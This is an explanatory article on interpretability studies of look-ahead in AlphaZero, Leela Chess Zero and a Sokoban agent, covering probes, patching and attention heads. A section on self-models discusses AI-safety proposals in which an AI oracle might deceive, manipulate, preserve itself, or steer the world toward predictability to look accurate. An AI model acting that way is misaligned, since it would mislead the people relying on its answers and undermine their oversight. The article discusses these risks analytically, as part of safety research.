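# Learned look-ahead in game-playing neural networks, and whether it involves a model of the self

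## What are these networks, and how does one look inside them?

Learned look-ahead is a trained neural network's internal use of information about later moves to choose its current one. Conventional chess programs look ahead because programmers wrote the procedure into them. They list the legal moves and the possible replies, continue to some depth, and score the final positions. A neural network contains no such written procedure. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings come from training, so researchers have to examine it to learn how it picks a move. In recent years they have examined two chess networks, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, and a smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Some researchers report that the network they studied holds information about moves several turns away and uses it to choose its current move. If so, the network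 represents something about its own future, but it is unclear whether that amounts to a model of itself.

Chess players often count a turn by White and a turn by Black together as one move. In research on these networks, a move usually means one player's turn, so if the network moves first, the opponent's reply is the second move and the network's next turn is the third.

### Two predictions and a search

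A policy network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, while a value network predicts how the game will end from that position. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, combines the two in one network with two outputs. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write it as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, θ is the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), p is the list of move probabilities, and v is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

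A hand-written program called Monte Carlo tree search uses this network to run many simulations from the current position. In each simulation, it moves down the tree of possible continuations, and at every position it favours moves that the policy network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network scores that position, and the program credits the score to the moves that led there. The search visits promising moves more often, and at the end the engine plays the most visited move.

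The same search supplies the training material. AlphaZero plays against itself, with the search choosing the moves for both sides. Suppose that in some position the policy network gives 60% to move A, 30% to B and 10% to C, and that the search, after 600 simulations, has visited A 150 times, B 420 times and C 30 times. The engine will probably play B, and the policy network's training target for this position becomes 25%, 70% and 5%. Training then nudges the parameters to shrink a penalty:

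l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong prediction of the result z. The second penalizes a gap between the network's probabilities p and the visit shares π. In the example, it falls from about 1.09 to its minimum of about 0.75 as p changes to match π. The last term keeps the parameters from growing large. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero with random parameters and gave it only the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the leading hand-built engine, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

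All of that strength comes from the network and the search together. The search clearly looks ahead, but whether the network does too is an open question. Training rewards the network for producing in one pass what a search needed hundreds of evaluations to find. It might do this with a vast stock of patterns, or it might have learned to do some of the searching internally. The studies of chess networks therefore turn off the external search and examine what the network computes by itself.

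### Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero is not public, and most of the detailed work uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that follows the same recipe and is among the strongest in the world. Its newer networks are transformers, the type of network used in language models. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model splits text into tokens that are roughly words. Each square has its own list of numbers, which every layer updates using attention heads, small units that let one square take in information from others. A move's final score depends only on the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

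This layout lets researchers examine what the network represents at a particular square, such as h4. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Leela normally receives several past positions along with the current one. As *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) explains, they retrained the network slightly to take only the current board, which makes altered positions easier to construct and does not weaken its play. The orientation of the board also matters for the question of the self. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, the fullest account of the design, flip the board so that the player to move always sits at the same edge.

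The network is strong even without search, when it chooses each move from a single pass. Chess strength is measured in Elo, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead of another scores about three points out of four. Jenner and colleagues report a rating above 2600 for the policy network alone on Lichess, a free online chess site. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested the same network on the same site and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit, though they made it choose its first five moves partly at random. Monroe and colleagues give a newer network a rating of 2374, on a scale they anchored to another model's published figure. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a further Leela network, BT4, as grandmaster-level, but the paper's own match against a person was a 5–0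 win over one player rated above 2100. These ratings come from different pools and can't be compared directly, but each puts the network far above most people who play chess.

Monroe and colleagues also tested the same network by using its value output to score the position after each legal move and playing the move that scored best. It gained about 90 points this way. But this method already involves looking one move ahead outside the network, so the policy network's single pass is cleaner to study.

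### Sokoban

Sokoban is a one-player puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8×8 grid with walls and has to get four boxes onto four targets. When the agent steps into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction, but it can never pull one. A box in a corner is therefore stuck, since the agent would have to stand inside the wall to push it out, and the puzzle becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. Researchers use Sokoban to study planning because a move that looks natural can make the level unsolvable, and the mistake may not show until many steps later. Solving Sokoban puzzles in general also belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

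The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent. It is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory from one step to the next, and it runs several internal rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three layers and three ticks per move, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It learned by trial and error over 250 million steps of play. It has no attached search program and was not given a model of the game, meaning a component that predicts what the board will look like after a given action. Researchers call such agents model-free. Any planning it does has to happen in its memory and ticks.

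### Reading activations

An activation is a number that a network computes while it processes one input. Unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every position. A layer of the Leela network above produces 768 unlabeled activations for each square. To test whether they contain some fact about the game, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict that fact from the activations.

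The simplest kind, a linear probe, fits on the back of an envelope. Imagine a network with just two activations per square, and a probe for the question "will a box leave this square later in the level?" On one square the activations are g = (2, −1). Training the probe on many examples has given it the weight vector w = (1, 0.5). The probe multiplies and adds:

logit = 1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

A logit is a score that can take any value, and a standard formula squeezes it into a probability:

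probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

So the probe predicts yes for this square, with 82% confidence. For another square, with activations (−1, 1), the logit is −0.5 and the probability is 38%. The weight vector is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

Real probes differ more in size than in kind. Bush and colleagues used a probe to predict the direction in which a box would next leave a given square, with five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. Each answer has its own vector of 32 weights, so there are 160 weights in all, too few to memorise much. They could fill in the correct answers only after the agent had finished the level, because the answers depend on what this particular agent went on to do. Some probes are a little more elaborate, such as the one Jenner and colleagues built to score pairs of squares.

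A probe can succeed even if the network neither computes nor uses the fact being probed for. The probe may be calculating the fact itself from whatever the activations preserve of the board. The usual check is to train an identical probe on the raw input. If it does just as well, the network has added nothing. It is harder to rule out that the network carries the information but never uses it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, say that their probes measure correlation between human concepts and activations "and not causation in any forms".

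A probe's failure is ambiguous too. Jenner later wrote that his first idea for the chess work was to probe for future board positions, but that it was unclear what format to look for. There may be several plausible future boards, and a network could store the most likely one, a blend, or one for each candidate move. A linear probe trained for one of these formats can miss the others.

### Changing activations

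Causal evidence comes from changing something inside the network and watching what it does. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on two positions, which Jenner and colleagues call clean and corrupted. The corrupted position differs from the clean one by something small, such as an added or missing piece. The experimenter then runs the clean position again, but replaces the activations at one chosen place, such as the square h4 after the tenth layer, with those from the corrupted run and lets the calculation continue. If the right move loses much of its probability, that place held information that differs between the two positions and that the answer depended on.

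The corrupted position determines what the test can detect. Jenner found that using a random other position makes many parts of the network seem important. His team therefore searched automatically for small changes to a position that disrupted the strong network's choice of move but barely affected a smaller, weaker version of Leela. Parts of the strong network that respond to such a change are more likely to reflect something the weaker network lacks.

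Researchers usually report patching results in log odds. For a probability p, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), the same quantity as the logit in the worked probe. Jenner and colleagues report a fall of 1.88 for one of their interventions. If a move starts at 50%, where the log odds are 0, a fall of that size takes the log odds to −1.88 and the probability to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. The same fall can change the probability by a very different amount from another starting point.

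| Probability before | Log odds before | After a fall of 1.88 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.72 | 94% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 50% | 0.00 | −1.88 | 13% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −4.08 | 2% |

In each row the odds shrink by the same factor, about 6.6, so log odds are a fair way to compare effects across positions. But the network may still play the same move after a large fall in log odds, as it would at 99%.

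Ablation is a cruder method. The experimenter switches off part of the network, usually by setting it to zero, and sees what the network can no longer do. The part can be as small as a single attention weight, as in Jenner and colleagues' work on Leela. Each of Leela's 360 attention heads computes a 64 by 64 table of these weights, one for every pair of squares, so a single pass involves about 1.5 million of them. The network may never encounter a zero in that part during normal operation, so some of the damage can come from the unusual value rather than the lost information. Patching largely avoids this problem because the substituted numbers come from a real position.

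With steering, the experimenter pushes activations in a chosen direction to bring about a particular change in behaviour. In the earlier toy probe, the weight vector was (1, 0.5) and the square had activations (2, −1). Subtracting twice the weight vector changes the activations to (0, −2), which lowers the logit to −1 and the probe's output from 82% to 27%. The arithmetic guarantees this drop, so it proves nothing about the network. But if the agent now leaves the box where it is, that is causal evidence that the network itself relies on the direction the probe found. Bush and colleagues moved from probing to intervention in this way, trying to make their agent form and carry out plans that they had chosen for it. Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from its preference for safe moves.

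### Look-ahead, search and planning

The three words stand for claims of different strength. Jenner defines look-ahead in a post that shares the paper's title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A network looks ahead if it represents future moves along a line of play and uses them to decide on its present move. His team worked with chess puzzles in which one line is clearly best. This line, with the best play for both sides, is called the principal variation. Search also requires comparing several possible lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it followed a single promising line, registered that it ends badly, and fell back on a safe-looking move without examining where that move leads. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he says his experiments do not show it.

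Bush and colleagues define planning by three requirements. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. Earlier definitions also required an explicit model of the environment, which would have excluded model-free agents by definition. The evaluation requirement does the most to separate planning from weaker abilities. A network that stored its next five actions but never revised them when they led to a dead end would not meet it.

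Some readers doubt even the weakest of these claims. A commenter under Jenner's post suggested that the network may recognise patterns that span several moves. It could learn, for instance, that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the enemy king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook is ready to come to the h-file. The follow-up would then be part of the pattern, and the network would not have to step through the positions in between. Probes alone can hardly distinguish this from look-ahead, because in both cases they could read the later move from the activations.

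### Why ask about a self-model?

The interest in self-models comes largely from AI safety, where some proposals depend on systems that have no knowledge of themselves. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, with no concept of "me". Its world model would not specially mark the system itself, any part of it or any consequence of it. The model might include news reports about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, but the system would have no way to connect that project with its own running. Byrnes argued that deception, manipulation and self-preservation would then be impossible, since all three require a link between the system's own outputs and events in the world. His example of a self-aware system was a traditional reinforcement learning agent, because its models include a special concept of its own actions. By that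 standard, a Sokoban agent that represents its own later pushes would seem to be self-aware. Yet in the discussion under the post, Byrnes counted a chess program among the harmless cases because it searches only through positions of the game and cannot reason about anything outside it.

Commenters doubted that anyone could build the oracle. One pointed out that a system predicts the world better if it represents itself as a thing that affects the world, and saw no way to tell in advance whether a given system would turn out self-unaware. Another argued that a process can do harm without self-knowledge, and imagined a program that only tries to fill memory with zeros and accidentally exploits a security hole. Byrnes withdrew two of his examples, and about two weeks later his follow-up, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle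 and suggested that it might make good world models harder to build. He has since added a note that the wider direction no longer excites him. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) warns that if people judge an oracle by the accuracy of its predictions, it has an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable. The first commenter's practical objection also still applies, because anyone who wants a system without a self-model needs a way to check that it has none. A small network that plays one game is about the easiest place to try.

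## What did concept probing find in AlphaZero?

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, and researchers first looked inside its network to find out whether it had still learned concepts that human players would recognise. In 2021, McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested this by training probes for about two hundred chess concepts. Look-ahead was a side question, but some of the concepts involve possible future moves, and the team concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search.

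### Two hundred concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. The concept "bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, whose programmers had already written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility, and programmed another 116 themselves. Because a program computes nearly all the labels, they could label hundreds of thousands of positions. They drew the positions from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase database. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions, or somewhat fewer for rare concepts, and scored them on held-out positions.

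The network has 20 layers, and each produces 256 activations for every square, or 16,384 in all. With so many numbers to draw on, a probe could fit its training positions by chance, so the team penalised large weights. For a concept with a numerical value, they looked for the weights w and the offset b that minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here z stands for one layer's activations on one position, c for the true value of the concept, and N for the number of positions. The term ‖w‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the weights, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which leaves a probe that relies on a small fraction of the activations. The score is

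r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 0.75 means the probe removes three quarters of the error that a constant guess would make. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of yes and no cases and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer, and repeated this on copies of the network saved during a training run of a million steps. In the version published in *PNAS* in 2022, they note that the resulting grid includes baselines, because layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is a network with random parameters.

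### What the network learned, and when

Stockfish's total score, its overall evaluation of a position, is the most complex concept on the list. Probes for it scored poorly until about 16,000 training steps, then improved and levelled off around step 128,000. From step 64,000 onwards, they scored above 0.75 at a depth of ten layers or more. Scores for many other concepts began to rise sharply around step 32,000. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results.

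In the trained network, most scores rose over about the first ten layers and then stayed flat. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select the move or compute things outside their list of concepts. If the network does work out lines of play, the later layers are an obvious place for it to do so, but few concepts on the list could test for this. A few concepts behaved differently. The score for Stockfish's "threats" peaked at an early layer and then dropped, so the network may use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Some pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a player's only bishop, were hard to read at any layer.

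The team also checked which concepts predict the network's value output. Material, the balance of pieces, predicted it from about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility did from about step 32,000.

Kramnik, who looked through games between copies from different stages of training, thought that AlphaZero picked up tactics before long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this is because the search came to look further ahead during training. An untrained policy network spreads its probability evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, so the search spreads its effort evenly too. By the end of training, the probability was spread as if over about seven or eight equally likely moves, so the same number of simulations could follow each line further. A policy network can therefore let the whole program look further ahead even if the network itself doesn't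 look ahead. The team calls its evidence for Kramnik's ordering circumstantial. In games from sharp openings, the copy from step 64,000 beat the one from step 32,000 by an estimated 365 Elo points, compared with 343 in games from quiet openings.

### How far into the future do the concepts reach?

The concepts fall into groups according to what their labels depend on.

| The label depends on | Examples | Result |
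|---|---|---|
| The pieces as they stand | piece counts, pinned pieces, whether the player to move is in check | piece counts readable at every layer, even from the input; check readable better after several layers |
| One move that a player could make | capturing the enemy queen, giving check, the opponent giving mate | queen captures and mate threats readable with high accuracy, which rises with depth |
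| The next move that a person did make | a capture on one of eight chosen squares | plotted without discussion |
| Two or more further moves | none | |

Some concepts in the top row are relevant to the distant future. Stockfish gives a bonus for a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop, and increases the bonus as the pawn nears the far edge of the board, where it can become a queen. That may be many moves away, but the formula uses only the pawn's current position, so a probe could match it without representing any of the moves in between.

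The evidence for look-ahead comes mainly from probes for mate threats. McGrath and colleagues labelled a position "yes" if the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Probes for this label kept improving with depth throughout the network, which the team took as a sign that the network works out the opponent's possible moves and their consequences. They add that training on the results of AlphaZero's search pushes the network to do this, and they think it has led to "at least a single-move lookahead" inside the network.

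"Lookahead" has a weaker meaning here than in Jenner's later definition. A mate threat is a fact about the current board plus one hypothetical move. The probe gives no evidence that the network connects the threat to its own candidate moves, for instance by representing which ones stop the mate. The rise in accuracy with depth also has a simpler explanation, at least in part. AlphaZero's convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring squares, so computing a bishop's move across the whole board takes several layers. McGrath and colleagues say this would make scores for threats rise steadily.

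The other evidence came from the probe's mistakes. The researchers took the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 and looked at the most extreme 0.05% of its errors, about 15 positions out of 30,000. In 12 of them the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in the middle of an exchange because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the capture into account. The researchers had not searched for a striking case, since this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. The errors are good evidence that the activations register a capture one move away, but they don't show that the network looks further ahead.

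None of the concepts concerned AlphaZero itself. Many come in two versions, "mine" and "opponent", but "mine" refers to whoever is to move, and the positions came from games between people. The concept closest to a fact about the player is whether a capture happens on the next move, because that depends on the player's decision, but in this dataset the player was human. With labels from AlphaZero's own games, the same probe would test for self-prediction, though only a shallow kind, because the network already outputs its next move.

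### Factors without labels

Probes can detect only the concepts researchers think to test, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels. It approximates the 256 activations on each square as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, called factors, with no negative weights or pattern entries. They extracted 36 factors per layer, 720 in all, and plotted each factor's weights on the board to see where it was active.

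Some of the drawings are easy to interpret. One factor in the first layer marks squares that the player's pieces can reach diagonally, up to three squares away, and later layers extend the range. A factor in the third layer appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves for the player, such as capturing an undefended queen. These drawings support the probing results, since the network apparently represents possible moves for both sides. But they show only moves available now, not a sequence of moves. The team could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. They also say that no interpretation of this kind should be treated as settled until it has been checked numerically, ideally by changing the input.

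McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the probes. If one channel of the network is active on the enemy queen's square whenever a capture is possible, a probe restricted to few weights will cover only the squares where this happens most often, and will score below 1 even though the channel contains all the information. A high score can also mislead, because the network may represent something that only correlates with the concept. An experimenter could test for this by changing the concept and observing the effect, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen puts the king in check. Changing the activations instead may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

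Around the same time, Forde, Lovering and colleagues did a similar analysis of AlphaZero trained on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. McGrath and colleagues note that this analysis covered how the network uses concepts as well as how it represents them.

### Concepts taken from the search

In the next large study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have, instead of human ones. They were especially interested in "dynamic concepts", which explain a sequence of moves rather than a single position.

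To find one, they ran AlphaZero's search from a position and took the line it preferred together with a line it had explored and rated clearly worse. They fed the positions along both lines through the network and recorded the activations. A concept is then a direction v in activation space along which the preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

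Suppose a layer had just two activations, with values (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in the rejected one. Along the direction v = (1, 0), the preferred line scores 2 against 1 at the first step and 3 against 1 at the second, so v meets the conditions using a single activation. A vector of zeros would also meet them, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the scores. If the preferred line is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. AlphaZero's input, like Leela's, flips with the player to move, so for a concept that belongs to one player the team compared only every other position.

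They used positions where the final AlphaZero and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves, reasoning that whatever separates the two must be hard to learn. They then tested the candidate concepts in two ways.

The team kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they collected example positions and chose as the student the latest saved copy of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final network in under 20% of them. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

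A concept also had to be novel. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games through the network, and counted the independent directions that each set of activations occupied. At layer 19, the last before the network splits into its policy and value parts, AlphaZero's games occupied 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The team kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games, which removed another 27.1%. This test can show that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but a grandmaster might still know the idea.

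In one experiment, Schut and colleagues tested for a causal effect, not only a correlation. They took puzzles sorted by strategic theme, extracted a direction in the network's activations for each theme by contrasting lines in the search, and steered the network along it. The policy network then chose the correct move more often, and the gains were largest for the directions that had done best on held-back positions. So at least some of these directions affect the network's choice of move.

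### Teaching four grandmasters

In the final test, four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and a right move with wrong reasoning did not count. The 2023 version reports percentages and a total number of puzzles for each player. These figures fit 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, and the last column is based on those counts.

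| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of players who practised on unrelated puzzles, and the puzzles used before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says that the results "suggest an improvement", which is about as strong a claim as these numbers can support.

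### The network's foresight or the search's?

One of the puzzles shows the difficulty. White can develop a bishop to e3 immediately, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, so that Black will attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreats to e3. The detour helps White in one critical line, though it seems to waste time. In that line, White gives up the queen on the ninth move, counting each player's turn separately, and comes out better because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, White loses.

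Choosing the bishop move for this reason requires looking a long way ahead, but the line comes from the search, which went through the positions one by one. The concept vectors also depend on the search, since Schut and colleagues took their activations from positions it had already reached. The direction v may capture much of why one future is better than another, but it doesn't show that the network represents any of that future in its activations while it processes the starting position. The student networks learned to pick the right first move in a single pass, but they could have done so just by learning what kind of position calls for it.

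These directions are also only loosely linked to human ideas. Schut and colleagues connected their concepts to familiar ones, such as gaining space, wherever one helped predict the presence of another. This produced 29% of all possible connections, so a single connection is weak evidence of what a concept means.

Evidence that the network itself looks ahead would have to come from a single forward pass with search turned off, as in Jenner and colleagues' tests on Leela.

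## Does Leela's chess network use later moves to choose its present one?

Jenner and colleagues report that in many tactical positions Leela's network, run without search, holds information about the third move of the best line and uses it to choose the first. In their June 2024 preprint, which covered only the choice of move, they called this an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead. For the later conference version they kept the main figures, repeated the tests on the value output with broadly similar results, and called the findings "clear evidence".

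### Knight to g6

One of the paper's puzzles can serve as the example throughout. White has a single winning move, a knight to g6, which gives check to the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. This moves the pawn off the h-file, and White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The knight move gives up a piece and is good only because of the rook move that follows, so a player who just counted pieces would reject it.

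For the network to choose the knight move for that reason, it must represent somewhere that a rook on h4 will be decisive, and that information must affect the knight move's score. A move's score depends only on the two squares the move involves, so the information must reach g6 or the knight's starting square by the last layer. The team guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

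In each of a layer's 24 attention heads, every square produces a query and a key, each a list of 32 numbers. To find how much g6 takes in from h4, the head multiplies each number in g6's query by the matching number in h4's key and adds up the products to get a score. A small extra component, specific to Leela, adjusts the scores using the whole board. The head then converts the scores for all 64 squares into weights that sum to 1. The weight for the pair (g6, h4) is the share of what g6 takes in through this head that comes from h4.

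Each layer also has a part that processes every square separately, but it is unusually small, so the network relies on attention more than most transformers do. To help with the geometry of chess, the input for each square includes 64 yes-or-no values that mark which squares some piece could reach from it in one move.

### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

The team started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has one winning move and comes with its principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long. Many of these puzzles are easy enough to solve by recognising a familiar pattern, so the team discarded any that a much weaker network could solve. This network, Little Demon 2, has 390,000 parameters, about 280 times fewer than Leela. A puzzle had to meet three conditions to stay in the set:

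| Condition | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The small network misses the player's moves | at most 10% on each of them | simple patterns don't suffice |
| Leela finds the player's moves | at least 50% on each of them | the researchers know which line to look for |
| The opponent's reply is obvious | at least 50% from the small network | the third move is predictable |

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601. The original team chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on the experiments. Adjusting them might have led the team to select the puzzles that gave the answer they wanted.

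The second condition excludes puzzles that Leela fails, because the researchers wouldn't know which line of play to look for. Each puzzle has only one right line, but a network that fails might be following any of many wrong ones.

The first condition covers every move the player makes, so in the knight puzzle the small network also gives the rook move a probability of at most 10%, even when the pawn has already taken the knight and the rook move is immediate mate. A network that weak will miss many moves that don't require deep calculation, so Leela could be solving some of these puzzles with a larger stock of patterns. The filter makes look-ahead more likely to matter in the remaining positions, but doesn't guarantee that it matters in any of them. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

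### A pawn that spoils the mate

To find a corrupted position for each puzzle, the team generated a few hundred candidates, each with a single change. They added a pawn of either colour, removed a pawn, or moved some other piece to an empty square, and threw out illegal positions.

The change had to push Leela's probability for the original move below 10% while barely affecting the small network's move probabilities. The team rejected any change that lowered the small network's log odds for the move by more than 0.2, for instance from 10% to 8.3%. They also rejected changes that clearly improved the position for the player to move, since the original move might then become less likely just because a better one, such as taking a free queen, had appeared. From the remaining changes, they picked the one that altered the small network's move probabilities least.

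In the knight puzzle, the chosen change is on h6. It is presumably an added pawn that blocks the rook's check, because only adding or removing a pawn changes a single square, and the mate needs an open line from h4 to h8. White's knight move then just loses a knight. To detect this, a network has to connect a pawn on h6 with a rook that is still on d4.

### The square where the rook will land

For each puzzle, the team then patched one square after one layer, in all 64 × 15 = 960 combinations, and each time measured how far the log odds of the correct first move fell.

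In the knight puzzle, the square that matters most changes with depth. In early layers it is h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In late layers it is g6, where the network reads off the score of the knight move. Both follow from the design of the network and the test. In the middle layers it is h4, which is empty in both positions and not involved in the knight move.

Over the whole set of puzzles, patching the target square of the third move after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the team took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's target and the corrupted square. These maxima averaged 0.55, a fall that would take a move from 50% only to 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle, whereas the third move's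 target is fixed in advance.

The effects vary a good deal between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, a podcast interview (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often reducing a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but that some puzzles show no effect. His team looked at a number of these by hand and could explain them individually, though he conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince anyone else. He called the inconsistency one of the big reasons for scepticism.

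### Why did the opponent's reply matter less?

If the network follows the line knight, pawn, rook, the pawn's capture should also affect its choice of move. The knight puzzle can't isolate this effect, because the pawn captures the knight on g6, so both moves have the same target square. In puzzles where the second move has its own target square, patching that square had little effect.

Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but offer two possible reasons. The first is that the opponent's reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, because they were filtered for that. The second is that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. If the network no longer represented the pawn capture, moving the knight to g6 would look at least as good as before.

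Patching the opponent's moves may also have a weak effect because patching can only reveal information that differs between the clean and the corrupted position. Black takes the knight with or without an extra pawn on h6. If the network represents that capture, it probably does so in much the same way in both runs, so swapping one version for the other has little effect. A weak patching effect is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores the opponent. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz used probes to read the opponent's moves from the same network's activations, although patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

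The team also doesn't know why the network seems to keep its information on the squares pieces move to and not on the squares they leave. In the knight puzzle, d4 is as much a part of the rook move as h4. Cruz sorted the puzzles by their starting squares and found that those squares had no significant direct effect either.

### From h4 to g6

Information stored on h4 can't help the network choose the knight move until it reaches g6. To find out how it gets there, the team patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads separately. L12H12, head 12 in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Layer numbers start at 0, so two more layers follow it.

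In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. If the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares, this would happen in about one in 4,096 puzzles. In the knight puzzle, the weight connecting these two targets is the one for (g6, h4).

The team then set only this weight, one of some 1.5 million, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. Few of the team's other interventions had as much effect as removing this one weight.

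Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The network processes a single position in a single pass, but within that pass one square comes to represent a later move and another an earlier one, and the head copies information from the later move's square to the earlier move's. The order of the layers is consistent with this. The third move's target square is important around layers 10 and 11, and after layer 12 the first move's target square becomes important instead.

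L12H12 is probably not the only route, and the team expects that other heads carry similar information. Removing the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5 in most of the puzzles. Patching the head's whole output lowered them by only about 0.5 on average, compared with 1.88 for patching the square h4 and its counterparts.

### Heads that move like pieces

It remains to explain how the network could work out that a rook on h4 gives mate. The team examined the attention patterns of Leela's heads on random positions and found many heads whose weights follow the moves of one kind of piece. In a "knight head", a square takes in information mostly from squares a knight's move away. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread over all 15 layers. Queens seem to have only a handful of heads, and the team suspects that the network combines rook and bishop heads for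 them. They left out pawns, for which different heads seem to handle ordinary moves and captures, and kings, because few of the team's puzzles begin with a king move.

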